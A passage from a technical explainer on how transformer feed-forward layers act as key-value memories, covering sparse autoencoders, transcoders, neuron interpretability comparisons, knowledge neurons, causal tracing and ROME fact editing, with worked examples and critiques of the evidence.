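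The last layers can write the answer even at an angle of 55°, because contributions that each point away from a token can add up to point towards it. In the three-cell example, the two active contributions, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, each lie 45° away from token C, but their sum points exactly at it. Oskin found the same effect on a larger scale when he split the final logits into contributions from each layer. The last few feed-forward layers supplied nearly all of the winning token's score, with about a third of it coming from the final layer alone. Their contributions reinforced each other for that token and largely cancelled for the others.

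On average, the winning token took the lead permanently at layer 9.2 of 12, and at 39% of positions it did so only in the last layer. That is later than in the Wikipedia model, where about a third of the predictions matched the final answer near the bottom. Part of the gap arises because Geva and colleagues counted every match at a given layer, while Oskin required the token to keep the lead from that layer on. Oskin's averages cover only five of the nine models he trained. He excluded the other four as unusable, and in all four the feed-forward contributions pointed away from the final prediction, at angles above 100°.

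## Neurons or trained features as the cells of the memory

Superposition would break the link between one cell and one stored pattern, although the key-value formula would still hold. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to handle three kinds of text: coffee, Polish surnames and dates. Its input is $x=(a,b,c)$, where the three numbers are zero or positive and measure how strongly each kind is present. If the keys are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, coffee activates the first neuron, a surname activates the second, and a date activates both. The texts that activate the first neuron most strongly would therefore be a mix of coffee and dates. For a date, the layer writes the sum of both values, $v_1+v_2$, so neither cell alone holds what the layer has stored about dates.

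One remedy would be to train the model so that few neurons fire at once. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, describes a one-layer model trained this way in which one rarely active neuron still responded to "it's", "and/" and "many of". No other neuron fired to distinguish the three, but the model made sensible predictions for each because the rest of the residual stream indicated which one was present. Most researchers have therefore left the model as it is and trained a second network to describe it.

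### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $a$ of activations from one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a list much longer than $a$ itself. It first computes a strength for each direction and then adds the directions up:

$$h_j = \text{ReLU}(a\cdot p_j + b_j), \qquad \hat a = c + \sum_j h_j\, q_j .$$

Each $j$ is a candidate feature, with strength $h_j$ and direction $q_j$. Training adjusts all the vectors to minimise a loss, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives in its standard form:

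$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

An autoencoder trained on the output of a feed-forward layer describes that output, but not how the layer computed it. In the example, coffee together with a surname, $x=(1,1,0)$, and a date alone, $x=(0,0,1)$, both lead to the output $v_1+v_2$, so the autoencoder has to describe them identically. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing a feature back through the layer is also difficult. The feature usually depends on many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so a connection measured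 on one input may not hold on the next. For example, patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same.

### Transcoders

A transcoder reads the layer's input and predicts its output, so it imitates the computation. Anthropic had sketched the idea in its notes, and Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to test it thoroughly. With $x$ as the layer's input, the transcoder computes

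$$\text{TC}(x) = c + \sum_j \text{ReLU}(x\cdot k'_j + b_j)\, v'_j$$

and training minimises $\lVert \text{FF}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert^2$ plus the same kind of sparsity penalty.

Apart from the biases, this is the formula for a key-value memory with keys $k'_j$ and values $v'_j$. A transcoder usually has more cells than the layer it copies, and only a few of them are active on any token. In the example, three cells with keys $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ and values $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_1+v_2$ reproduce the layer exactly, and each responds to one kind of text. But these cells also distinguish a date from coffee together with a surname, although the layer's output is the same for both. Copying the layer's behaviour perfectly therefore does not prove that the layer itself uses the new cells.

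Transcoder cells are convenient for tracing circuits. If cell $i$ in one layer has coefficient $z_i$, its direct contribution to cell $j$ in a later layer, at the same position, is $z_i\,(v'_i\cdot k'_j)$. Only $z_i$ depends on the text, so the dot product describes the connection for all inputs. A cell's key can also be compared with token embeddings in this way. For one cell in GPT-2, the tokens that matched its key best included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which identified it as a detector of mostly Polish surnames before anyone had looked at any text. The neurons of an ungated layer also have input-independent connections, so this is a reason to prefer transcoders to autoencoders but not to neurons.

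Transcoders have also done well against autoencoders on other tests. Dunefsky and colleagues interpreted 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which was which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. That difference is too small to matter. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports a larger one. Paulo and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to pick out the texts that activate it. In Pythia-160M, with 32 features active at a time, the score was 78.7% for the transcoder and 70.2% for the autoencoder. They also added a linear map from input to output, which brought the transcoder's output closer to the layer's. The memory then produces only part of the output, and they did not interpret the linear part.

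*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an autoencoder on a model whose feed-forward layers each output, by design, a sum of a few known value vectors. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower than the autoencoder's, and its values were closer to the true ones. None of these comparisons tests whether either method improves on the neurons of an ordinary model.

### A comparison with the raw neurons

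Ye and colleagues asked that question in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They treated each neuron's coefficient as a feature and tested these features with SAEBench, a set of automatic tests designed for autoencoders. Their main results come from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 neurons, while the autoencoder and the transcoder each have about 16,000 features. They also tried a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons at each token.

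| Features | Automatic interpretability | Sparse probing | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| Randomly initialised model | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 |

For automatic interpretability, GPT-4o describes a feature from examples and then predicts which new texts activate it. Sparse probing picks the few features that differ most between texts with and without a property, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on them. Absorption measures how much a simple concept, such as "starts with S", is spread across several features. Ye and colleagues concluded that neurons and trained features are similarly interpretable, with only a limited advantage for trained features.

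The random baseline weakens this conclusion. A random model, which has learned nothing, scores 0.679 for interpretability. Raw neurons score 0.031 above that and the autoencoder 0.103, so the neurons' gain is less than a third of the autoencoder's. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B it is nearly 60%, with scores of 0.751 for neurons, 0.817 for the autoencoder and 0.656 for the random model. The error margins in the paper are about 0.25 for each of these averages, so the data don't firmly establish whether neurons and the autoencoder differ in interpretability.

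The scale is also hard to interpret. As the paper describes the test, GPT-4o labels 14 texts per feature, two of which activate the feature. Answering "inactive" every time would then score 12/14, or 0.857, which is higher than any score in the table.

The ten most active neurons score 0.772, much closer to the autoencoder. But those ten explain only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, against 70% for the autoencoder and 64% for the transcoder, and they score below the random model in sparse probing. The full set of raw neurons reproduces the output perfectly but is harder to describe.

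The absorption result favours neurons more clearly, since neither version of the neurons spread first letters over several features. Autoencoders did better at removing a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, from a classifier (0.170 against 0.041). Ye and colleagues advise caution about this second test because its scores vary widely with the number of features removed.

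### Fifty features of each kind

One of the researchers then examined 50 randomly chosen features from each source, using the ten texts that activated each feature most.

| Features | Superficial pattern | Conceptual pattern | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

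About 70% of both the neurons and the autoencoder features were unreadable. More of the transcoder's features were readable, and the difference is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of 50, but most of the extra readable features respond to surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

There was only one annotator, so it is unknown how much the judgements would vary between people. The samples had no labels, but the annotator correctly guessed the source of 86% of the raw neurons, because neurons tend to have small and highly variable activations. The blinding therefore largely failed for the neurons, though it worked for the other three sources (13–28% correct, where chance is 25%).

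### Matching transcoder values to neurons

If a transcoder recovered the layer's own cells, its values should resemble the neurons' values. Ye and colleagues measured this resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a neuron as matched if its value had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some transcoder value, and as unmatched if its highest similarity was below 0.3. They found that 5.7% of neurons were matched and 41% were unmatched, as were 66% of transcoder features. They suggested that either the transcoder splits neurons into simpler parts or it introduces features that the layer doesn't have.

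The first explanation is more plausible than the figures alone make it seem, because an equal mixture of $n$ perpendicular values of the same length has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt n$ with each of them. The date cell in the example combines two neurons, so its cosine with each is 0.71, well short of a match. A cell that combined twelve neurons would have a cosine of 0.29 with each and count as unmatched, even though it consisted entirely of the layer's own values. The test also doesn't compare keys, so two cells could match in what they write but respond to different text.

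A match did go together with readability. Of 50 matched features, 23 showed a pattern, compared with 9 of 50 unmatched neurons.

### Why the first study found a pattern for every key

These results seem to contradict Geva and colleagues, whose annotators found a pattern for every key they examined. Much of the difference probably comes from the criteria. The first study accepted any pattern that recurred in three of 25 prefixes, so a neuron that responds to both coffee and dates would pass on either pattern. In the 2025 check, the annotator looked for one clear pattern across ten texts, and the same neuron could easily fail.

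The networks also differ. Geva and colleagues sampled every layer of an ungated model trained on Wikipedia, including the lower layers with their simpler patterns. Gemma-2-2B is a gated model trained on more varied text, and all 50 neurons sampled from it came from one middle layer. A gated neuron can also have a positive or negative activation, so it may respond to two unrelated kinds of input. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

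### Neurons inside the transcoder

A study from October 2026 gives neurons a better result. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, begin by treating each gated neuron as two cells, one per sign. If the gate reads $g$ and the second input vector reads $u$, a strongly active neuron has a coefficient close to

$$g\,u = \tfrac14\left[(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2\right].$$

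The coefficient is strongly positive when $g+u$ is large and strongly negative when $g-u$ is large, so the sum and the difference of the two input vectors serve as the keys of the two cells.

Shabalin was one of the researchers who recommended transcoders in 2025. He and Piotrowski later examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their features copy a single neuron. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its key and value both had a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 with the key and value of the same neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the transcoder's features, depending on model size, but 57.9% to 82.8% of all activations.

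These figures and the 5.7% that Ye and colleagues reported measure different things. Ye and colleagues used a much stricter cutoff of 0.9 and counted cells regardless of how often they fire, even though neuron features fire over ten times as often as the rest. They also looked at layer 13 of 26, and neuron features become common only from about the middle of a model onwards. The share of neurons with a counterpart in a transcoder also depends on the transcoder's width. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, it was 78% with 32,000 features and 93% with 256,000.

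Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for evidence that the remaining features correspond to something in the model. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. When each transcoder had 256,000 features, about 20,400 appeared in both runs, and about 62% of those were neuron features. They then compared Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change in a layer's input changes its output. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. A similarity of 0.3 is low, so the transcoder as a whole imitates the layer's outputs much better than it imitates the layer's response to small changes.

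The share of features that match neurons depends on how the transcoder was trained as well as on the model it describes. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the keys to the neurons' directions, 92% of features ended up aligned with a neuron on the key side, compared with 11% from a random start, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster.

Transcoder features still capture some patterns that single neurons miss. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with close to zero for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three neurons with mixed meanings, while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour. It is unclear whether the model uses these finer distinctions.

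### Strong and weak activations

Differences in how strongly neurons fire seem to explain some of the disagreement about them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as a transcoder feature's, but that neurons were less consistent when the examples came from the whole range of activations. This fits earlier evidence from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), which found 100 random autoencoder features from Claude 3 Sonnet significantly more interpretable on average than 100 random neurons. However, that autoencoder took the residual stream as input, so its features described the combined work of many layers.

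Weak activations matter less if the strong ones determine the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons, which at first replaced the layer poorly. After they trained a linear map to correct the result, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with a transcoder, even though the layer's output was less accurate than the transcoder's. So the 16% of variance explained by ten neurons may understate their influence on predictions. However, the comparison favoured the neurons, because the map was trained to match the original predictions and transcoders usually are not.

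Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested neurons as parts of circuits. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the layer's output as neurons, but these coordinates have no special status. Using the coefficients inside the layer instead made the circuits 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, they found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost fully accounted for the choice between singular and plural verbs. This circuit was as small and as accurate as one built from autoencoder features.

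The method picked out 257 neurons for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. Single neurons can therefore have a specific and predictable effect. But these 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

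### Feed-forward layers that depend only on the token

*MemoryLLM*, published in February 2026 by Jaiswal and colleagues at Apple, takes another route. It changes the architecture so that the memory is easier to query. The input of an ordinary feed-forward layer depends on the context, so no list could contain all of its possible inputs. In the new design, every feed-forward layer reads only the embedding $x_0$ of the current token:

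$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{Attn}(x_l) + \text{FF}_l(x_0).$$

Attention still reads the full stream, but a token such as "press" now produces the same feed-forward output in a given layer, whatever the sentence. After training, one can compute these outputs for all 128,256 tokens and store them in a table. For the version with about 1.2 billion parameters, which has 24 layers and vectors of length 2,048, the table contains about 6.3 billion numbers, nearly eight times as many as the weights it replaces. Fetching rows from ordinary storage as needed saves computation and fast memory.

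The restriction makes predictions worse. After training on 50 billion tokens, an ordinary model with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 19.7 on web text, and a *MemoryLLM* of the same total size had 22.1. Jaiswal and colleagues nearly closed the gap at the billion-parameter scale by moving three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a linear module that reads the residual stream. The ordinary model's advantage suggests that its feed-forward layers use context, which a table indexed by token cannot capture.

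Similar tokens activated similar sets of cells. When Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by their coefficients, they found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places. This is weaker evidence of organised storage than it seems, because the layer's only input is the token's embedding, and similar tokens often have similar embeddings.

They also tested which tasks depend most on the memory by halving the feed-forward contribution. Accuracy fell by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and by 70% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. On four tasks that they classed as reasoning, it fell by between 1% and 11%. They concluded that feed-forward memory matters more for recall than for reasoning. But on Winogrande, one of the reasoning tasks, the intact model was right only 52% of the time with two options to choose from, so its accuracy was already close to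 chance. The classification is also debatable, since the answer to a LAMBADA item depends on the passage. PIQA, a test of physical common sense, is better evidence, because the intact model scored 70% and lost only 3% of that.

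## Facts stored in feed-forward layers

A cell that promotes "part" after "owing in large" stores a phrase. Storing a fact is harder because the model has to produce it in response to many wordings. For example, "The capital of Ireland is" and "Ireland's capital city is called" should both lead to "Dublin". If feed-forward layers hold facts, researchers should be able to find the cells or weights behind an answer and change the answer by editing them. Two groups reported success in 2021 and 2022, but their methods located facts in different parts of the network.

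### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanked-out words and has 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into several prompts with the answer left blank. For every prompt, they scored how much each neuron at the blank contributed to the right answer. If $\bar w$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the activation is set to $w$, the score is

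$$\text{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha .$$

This method, called integrated gradients, raises the activation from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect of each small step. A single gradient at the actual value could be close to zero if the probability had already levelled off. Because the formula changes only one neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar w)-P(0)$, which is how much the probability falls when that neuron alone is ablated. If "Dublin" had a probability of 0.60 with the neuron active and 0.45 with it set to zero, the score would be 0.15.

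For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that most prompts for the same fact had in common, which removed neurons that respond to a particular wording. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. For each relation, they adjusted the proportion of prompts that had to share a neuron until the average fell between two and five, so the procedure produced the range that later papers cite when they claim that two to five neurons store a fact.

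The neurons were fairly specific to each fact. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. The neurons also responded to the relation and not just to the names. For the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital, the sentences that activated them most strongly described Dublin as "the capital and largest city", while sentences that only mentioned Dublin and Ireland activated them weakly.

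Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The drop is partly expected, because the score used to choose the neurons already measures the effect of ablation. About 70% of the probability also remained without the neurons that supposedly store the fact.

Dai and colleagues also tried rewriting facts, which is a harder test. They took the values of about four neurons, subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same edit to random neurons never did this. The chosen neurons therefore influence the model's answer, but editing them was usually not enough to control it.

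### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for whole layers and positions instead of single neurons. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with a form of denoising that they called causal tracing. It takes three runs:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its internal vectors.
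2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer predict "Seattle".
3. They repeat the noisy run with one internal vector restored to its value from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

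Meng and colleagues then restored the stream in an early layer but held the later feed-forward outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect. It still did when they held the later attention outputs at their noisy values instead. The restored information therefore had to pass through feed-forward layers in the middle of the network to be useful.

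For "The Colosseum is in", these results favour the second of the two possible routes to "Rome", in which feed-forward layers supply the city at the landmark's position and attention carries it to the end of the prompt. Dai and colleagues had found most of their neurons in the top layers of BERT. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank where the model writes its answer, and BERT can read the text on both sides of it.

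### Inserting a fact with a rank-one edit

If a middle layer stores a fact, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Let $W$ be the layer's second matrix, with the cells' values as its columns, and let $k$ be the list of the layer's memory coefficients on some input. The layer's output is then $Wk$. Meng and colleagues call $k$ a key, but it contains the coefficients of every cell, whereas each key discussed so far belongs to one cell.

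They treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. Suppose $W$ stores many pairs $(k_n, v_n)$, so that $Wk_n \approx v_n$, and minimizes the total squared error on them. They want a matrix $\hat W = W + \Delta$ that maps a new $k_*$ exactly to a new $v_*$ while adding as little error as possible on the stored pairs.

Because $W$ is already the best fit, its errors satisfy $\sum_n (Wk_n - v_n)k_n^\top = 0$. The cross terms vanish when one expands the new error, which leaves

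$$\sum_n \lVert \hat W k_n - v_n\rVert^2 = \sum_n \lVert W k_n - v_n\rVert^2 + \sum_n \lVert \Delta k_n\rVert^2 .$$

Only the last sum depends on the edit. With $C = \sum_n k_n k_n^\top$, it equals the trace of $\Delta C \Delta^\top$. The constraint is $\Delta k_* = r$, where $r = v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the desired output and the current one. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives $\Delta C = \lambda k_*^\top$ for some vector $\lambda$, hence $\Delta = \lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. Inserting this into the constraint fixes $\lambda$, and the result is

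$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*} .$$

The update is rank-one, meaning it is the product of one column vector and one row vector. It doesn't require a list of the facts already in the layer. The matrix $C$ records only which combinations of cells are often active, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text.

A layer with two cells shows what $C$ does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that the output equals the coefficients. Nine stored texts give $k=(1,0)$ and one gives $k=(0,1)$, which makes $C$ a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1. A new subject has $k_*=(1,1)$ and currently produces the output $(1,1)$, but the new fact requires $(1,3)$. So $r=(0,2)$, $C^{-1}k_*=(0.11,1)$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*=1.11$, which gives

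$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.2&1.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.2&2.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited layer maps $(1,1)$ to $(1,3)$, as required. The output changes by 0.2 for each of the nine common texts and by 1.8 for the rare one, so the total squared disturbance is $9\times0.04+3.24=3.6$. An update that ignored $C$ would have split the change equally between the two cells, for a disturbance of 10. The formula therefore puts most of the change in the cell that fewer stored texts use. The output still changes somewhat for any text whose coefficients overlap with $k_*$.

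In a real model, Meng and colleagues computed $k_*$ by placing the subject after each of 50 short random pieces of text and averaging the coefficients at the subject's last token. They then used gradient descent to find a layer output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, while penalizing changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on false facts to which the model initially assigned low probability. The table gives results for 7,500 of these in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the new answer was more probable than the true one. The last shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

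| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in other contexts and still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, which matched the average result of causal tracing.

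The knowledge neurons method barely improved on the unedited model. The two methods also imply different units of storage. Dai and colleagues looked for a fact in a few neurons, while ROME changes every value in the layer slightly, in proportions that depend on the subject. Meng and colleagues note that their view differs from Geva and colleagues' neuron-by-neuron interpretation.

### What a successful edit reveals about location

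If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best at the layers where its tracing effect is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They edited each fact at several layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

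The strength of the tracing effect had almost no relationship to edit success. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's high success rate partly explains this result. It scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much of it unexplained, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

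Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. This is plausible because ROME searches for an output that produces the new answer, without having to find the old answer. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can determine the answer, but not that it supplied the answer before the edit.

Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact, which fits edits that succeed at many layers. The conjecture protects the memory interpretation from this objection, but it also means that a successful edit no longer confirms where a fact is stored. It relies on earlier evidence that transformer layers can be swapped with little damage, and Hase and colleagues cite a different study in which rearranging them did great damage. The evidence about token position is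 stronger. Averaged over many facts, both tracing and editing point to the subject's last token, although Hase and colleagues note that nobody had checked this fact by fact.

### Grammar in the same kind of neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the method of Dai and colleagues to a rule of grammar rather than a fact about the world. English requires "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. Niu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of sentences to search BERT for the neurons behind this choice. One neuron appeared in 93% of the noun pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Another appeared in every pairing with "these" or "those". The first neuron did not appear in any plural pairings, nor the second in any singular ones.

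The search always returns a handful of neurons because Niu and colleagues tuned the threshold to the same range of two to five. But the threshold does not explain why the search returned the same two neurons for so many nouns. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not included these words. By this method, grammatical number is as localised as a fact, and its neurons are in the same upper layers.

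These neurons had little influence on the final choice. The original model gave the correct word a higher probability than the incorrect one in every sentence of this test, and suppressing the neurons reversed this in at most 5.2% of the sentences. The corresponding figures for three related tests were between 2.0% and 2.7%. The plural neuron also raised the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before plural nouns but is not a plural word, as "scattered rioting" shows. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together and only approximates the grammatical rule.

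They also tested ROME on reversals and synonyms, which go beyond simple paraphrase. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still treated Ottawa as the capital when the prompt began with "Ottawa". After an edit that made a lawyer the person to see for a toothache, the model still gave a dentist as the person to see for "tooth pain". On larger sets of such examples, ROME nearly always changed the edited statement but did much worse on reversals and synonyms.

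Niu and colleagues propose that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", regularities in how tokens follow one another that people can often describe in terms of grammar or facts. On this view, a model's knowledge of Canada's capital must come from the whole circuit, including attention, and an edit to one feed-forward layer changes only one way of expressing that knowledge. They add that causal traces for grammar, and many for facts, do not show the clearly separate roles that Meng and colleagues described for feed-forward layers and attention.

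### Why reversals and synonyms are different objections

Meng and colleagues had themselves written that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing both directions takes two edits. Their model of storage explains why. ROME ties the new output to the coefficients at the last token of "Canada", and the prompt "Ottawa is the capital of" doesn't produce those coefficients because it doesn't contain "Canada". This failure under reversal is a reason to avoid the word "knowledge", but it is expected if the layer is a key-value memory.

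Synonyms are a more serious problem. If the lower layers had turned "toothache" and "tooth pain" into nearly the same vector before the edited layer, the edit would have applied to both. It did not, which suggests that the entry is tied to a wording rather than a concept, at least in this example. Such a memory is closer to the phrase storage that Geva and colleagues found than to a store of facts.

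Defenders of the key-value memory view can still say that "token expression patterns" are also stored pairs of an input pattern and an output, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. But the two sides predict different results for new wordings. The paraphrases in the original tests kept the subject's name and changed the words around it, and ROME passed 96.4% of those. When researchers reword the subject itself or ask about a consequence of the fact, edits transfer much less reliably. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits carried over to rephrased questions about 90% of the time, but only about 50% of the time to related questions, such as which city someone studied in after their university was changed.

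### Looking up an athlete's sport

These experiments changed facts without explaining how the weights produce them. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated how the weights do this in *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They chose Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, and a simple task in which the model has to complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with the right sport, in this case "basketball". The dataset covered 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

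The team described the route in outline. In the first two layers, attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward layers 2 to 6, counting from zero, turn the combination into a vector from which a linear map can extract the sport. Attention heads in later layers carry the sport to the end of the prompt. This matches the route Meng and colleagues proposed, except that the lookup happens in the early layers. For athletes whose names are two tokens long, the team reduced the lookup to those five feed-forward layers, ignoring the rest of the network up to that point. The reduced model still got 86% of the sports right on a filtered set of names.

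The five layers contain about 50,000 neurons, and the team couldn't explain how they work together. The lookup can't just add up separate associations for the first name and surname. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that shouldn't lead the model to associate the name Michael Duncan with the sport. The model has to detect the combination of names, which one neuron could do by computing $\text{ReLU}(m+j-1)$, where $m$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and $j$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise.

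Google DeepMind's team first tested whether many neurons work in this way, each detecting several full names and writing out what the model knows about those people. This would need only one step, and three results counted against it:

- Blocking the connections between the five layers damaged the lookup, so later layers use what earlier ones compute.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another.
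- In the median case, only about 23% of the response to the full name, beyond what the two names contributed separately, came from neurons that detected the combination themselves and passed it on directly.

Their second idea was that the early layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code, with similar names getting unrelated codes, and the later layers look the code up. If so, no linear classifier should be able to identify the sport from the early layers. But a classifier was already right about half the time on the input to the five layers, compared with a third for guessing, and its accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. These results rule out pure scrambling. A weaker version of the idea may be true, but the team found it very hard to test.

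Some individual neurons were interpretable. One neuron in layer 5 was more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and removing its effect raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But outside this task, it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to part of the word "goalkeeping".

### The case against meaningful intermediate steps

In a later post, Google DeepMind's researchers argued that they should have expected this failure. They distinguished properties that apply to a single example, such as being LeBron James, from those that apply to many, such as having the first name George. An algorithm that works on new inputs has to use the more general properties, which is why its intermediate steps can have meanings that people recognise.

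In a pure memorisation task, by definition, no general property helps predict the answer. If one did, a model could use it to make good guesses about new examples. The network's intermediate results must therefore be either general properties that don't help or arbitrary mixtures of individual cases, such as a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. One can write every neuron as a table of this kind and the network's output as a sum of tables, but this only restates what the network does. The researchers concluded that no explanation in terms of meaningful steps exists for pure lookup, apart from writing out the complete table.

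The argument is sound for the ideal case, but it doesn't fully support its conclusion. The definition allows a network to give every athlete a separate neuron, which people could easily read. But nothing in training favors that arrangement over a tangled one that works equally well.

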